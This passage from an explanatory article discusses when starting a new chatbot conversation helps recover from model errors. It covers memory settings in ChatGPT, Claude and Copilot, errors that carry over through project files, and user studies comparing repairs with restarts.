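ChatGPT's temporary chats can now use memory. When OpenAI announced memory in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it said temporary chats would not use it. Since 27 August 2026, users have been able to choose between a personalized and an unpersonalized version. Notebookcheck reported that the unpersonalized version remained the default, but it is worth checking before sending the first message because users can't change the setting afterwards. Even in an unpersonalized chat, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

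Saving a temporary ChatGPT conversation turns it into a regular one, which ChatGPT can then use for memory. Claude users can keep a conversation without using memory by switching memory off for that chat before sending the first message. Claude can still find the chat later when it searches past conversations.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all state that their products can keep separate memories from a chat after the user deletes it. If a failed chat left a false memory, the user has to find that memory in the settings and correct or delete it. Copilot also infers details from chat history, and these disappear within seven days if the user deletes every chat that mentioned them.

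Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT's project-only memory lets a chat refer only to other chats in the same project. These settings keep unrelated work out, but a new chat in the same project may still draw on the failed one. Incognito mode isn't available inside Claude's projects, so the user has to switch memory off for the chat.

In coding tools, errors often carry over to a new session through files. Claude Code reads standing instructions from CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, and a new task in IBM's Bob keeps its rules and project files. If the failed session wrote a wrong assumption into one of these files, the next session can pick it up again. IBM lists outdated comments and documentation among the causes of context poisoning, and a new task alone can't fix those cases. It advises users to point Bob to runnable tests when the comments and code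 disagree.

These descriptions cover what can carry over into a new chat, but not how often old mistakes carry over. Kwon's small test of two memory products showed that a tool can store an unverified remark as fact. To measure the risk in ordinary chatbots, researchers could plant a false assumption in one chat, repeat the request in a regular new chat and in one without personalization, and compare how often the assumption returns.

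### What the user loses

The more completely a new chat is separated from the old one, the more information the user has to supply again. In the lunch example, the user might have explained that an uncle uses a wheelchair, agreed with the model on a set menu, and phoned the first restaurant it suggested, only to learn that it was full. Without this information, the model in the new chat could recommend a restaurant with stairs, reopen the choice of menu, or suggest the full restaurant again.

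Losing the record of what failed is a particular problem because the same model, given the same request, may well try the same thing again. The user then concludes that restarting doesn't work, when the model only lacked information the user already had. In Morosini and colleagues' 20 Questions experiment, a restart that dropped the earlier answers took about five times as many interactions as selective repair.

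This is in tension with the advice to leave wrong answers out. One solution is to carry over the result of the failed attempt without the attempt itself. The user can write "The Harbour Restaurant is full that day" without including the old plan built around it. In programming, the user can write "increasing the timeout did not stop the crash" without pasting the unsuccessful patch. This matches Anthropic's advice to include what the user has learned, but it only works for conclusions the user has verified, because a statement like "The problem isn't in the database" may be another of the model's guesses.

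Users can also prepare for a reset before anything goes wrong. For larger programming jobs, Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user about the requirements, write a specification, and then implement it in a new session. The specification should name the files involved, state what is out of scope, and end with a test of the whole feature. This puts agreed decisions in writing from the start. The model can still add assumptions to the specification, so the user needs to read it before opening the new session.

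### Who restarts, and what prompts them

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) distinguishes three ways people respond to a misunderstanding. They can repair it with a direct correction, such as "I meant JavaScript, not Python", reformulate the same request in different words, or restart the conversation. The paper describes restarts as often following significant misunderstandings, either in the first response or over several exchanges.

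*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations and counted how users responded to friction. Users took active steps in 78.7% of the conversations where it occurred. Repairs made up 49.7% of their responses and reformulations 22.3%, while restarts occurred in only 0.8% of conversations. Reformulating was less successful than most alternatives and led to an unproductive outcome in 19.8% of cases.

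The 0.8% doesn't measure how often people follow the advice to open a new chat, because the study counted only restarts within the same thread and could not detect users who moved to another one. A same-thread restart, such as "forget all that and let's begin again", also leaves every old reply in the context. The user may feel they have started over, but the model's input is closer to Laban and Hayashi's recap condition than to a clean prompt.

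Counts of repairs and restarts also cannot show how many errors users fail to notice, because a user who believes a wrong date, for example, has no reason to correct it. Measuring this would require conversations with known errors and a record of whether and when each user noticed the error and what they tried next.

Users most often respond to an error by correcting the model in the same chat, but this has its own problems. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how five models handled such repairs in four-turn conversations, including some about unsolvable questions, and how they responded to misleading challenges. Each model was unreliable in its own way. Whether a model changes its answer after "are you sure?" is therefore weak evidence of whether the first answer was right.

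Products rarely suggest a new chat because an answer is wrong. ChatGPT tells users to start one when a conversation reaches its maximum length, as the user zhchu reported on OpenAI's forum in *Error on "The conversation is too long, please start a new one*. Anthropic also mentions a new conversation as an option when a message exceeds Claude's length limit. But on paid plans with code execution enabled, Claude summarizes older messages automatically, so most users rarely see that error. Summarizing lets a useful conversation continue, but it also removes one of the few occasions when a product would have suggested restarting.

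A chatbot can't directly detect that its answer is wrong, but it could respond to the signs that developers already describe to users. For example, after a third correction on the same point, it could offer to open a new chat with an editable list of requirements. It could also use Khalid and colleagues' uncertainty trigger, although this would miss errors that the model makes with confidence.

### Who should do the work

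The case for advising users to start a new chat is that it works with any model, takes only a message or two, and doesn't require waiting for a company to retrain anything. The advice would be useful even with much better models, because users would still need to supply missing facts, and separate chats for unrelated tasks would still save tokens.

Laban and Hayashi nevertheless call their recommendations "cumbersome" and regard them as a patch. They want developers to make models reliable over several turns. By their criteria, a model should have similar aptitude in single-turn and multi-turn conversations, and the gap between its good and bad multi-turn runs should be below 15 points. It should meet both conditions at an unmodified temperature of 1.

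That target is demanding. In the temperature test at that setting, the gap in sharded conversations was 41.0 points for GPT-4o and 49.8 for GPT-4o-mini. Even with the whole instruction in one message, the gaps were 17.8 and 16.0, still above the 15-point limit. Qwen2.5-7B's results in maths suggest that training can bring some models closer to the first condition.

Laban and Hayashi also doubt that software around the model can do this work for users, but the two methods they tried kept the old replies. Software that discards those replies and sends a consolidated prompt, as Khalid and colleagues' does, is more promising. It would need to show users the new prompt before sending it, or the prompt could include an assumption like "vegan" without anyone noticing.

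Advice to start a new chat depends on users noticing the problem, which is the strongest reason not to leave the burden with them. Laban and Hayashi point out that novices are less skilled at giving complete instructions from the start, so they are more likely to end up in conversations where models get lost. They may also be less able to recognize a wrong answer or combine their instructions into a good new prompt. An experienced programmer can see that a test still fails and clear the session, but someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may have nothing to compare the answer with.
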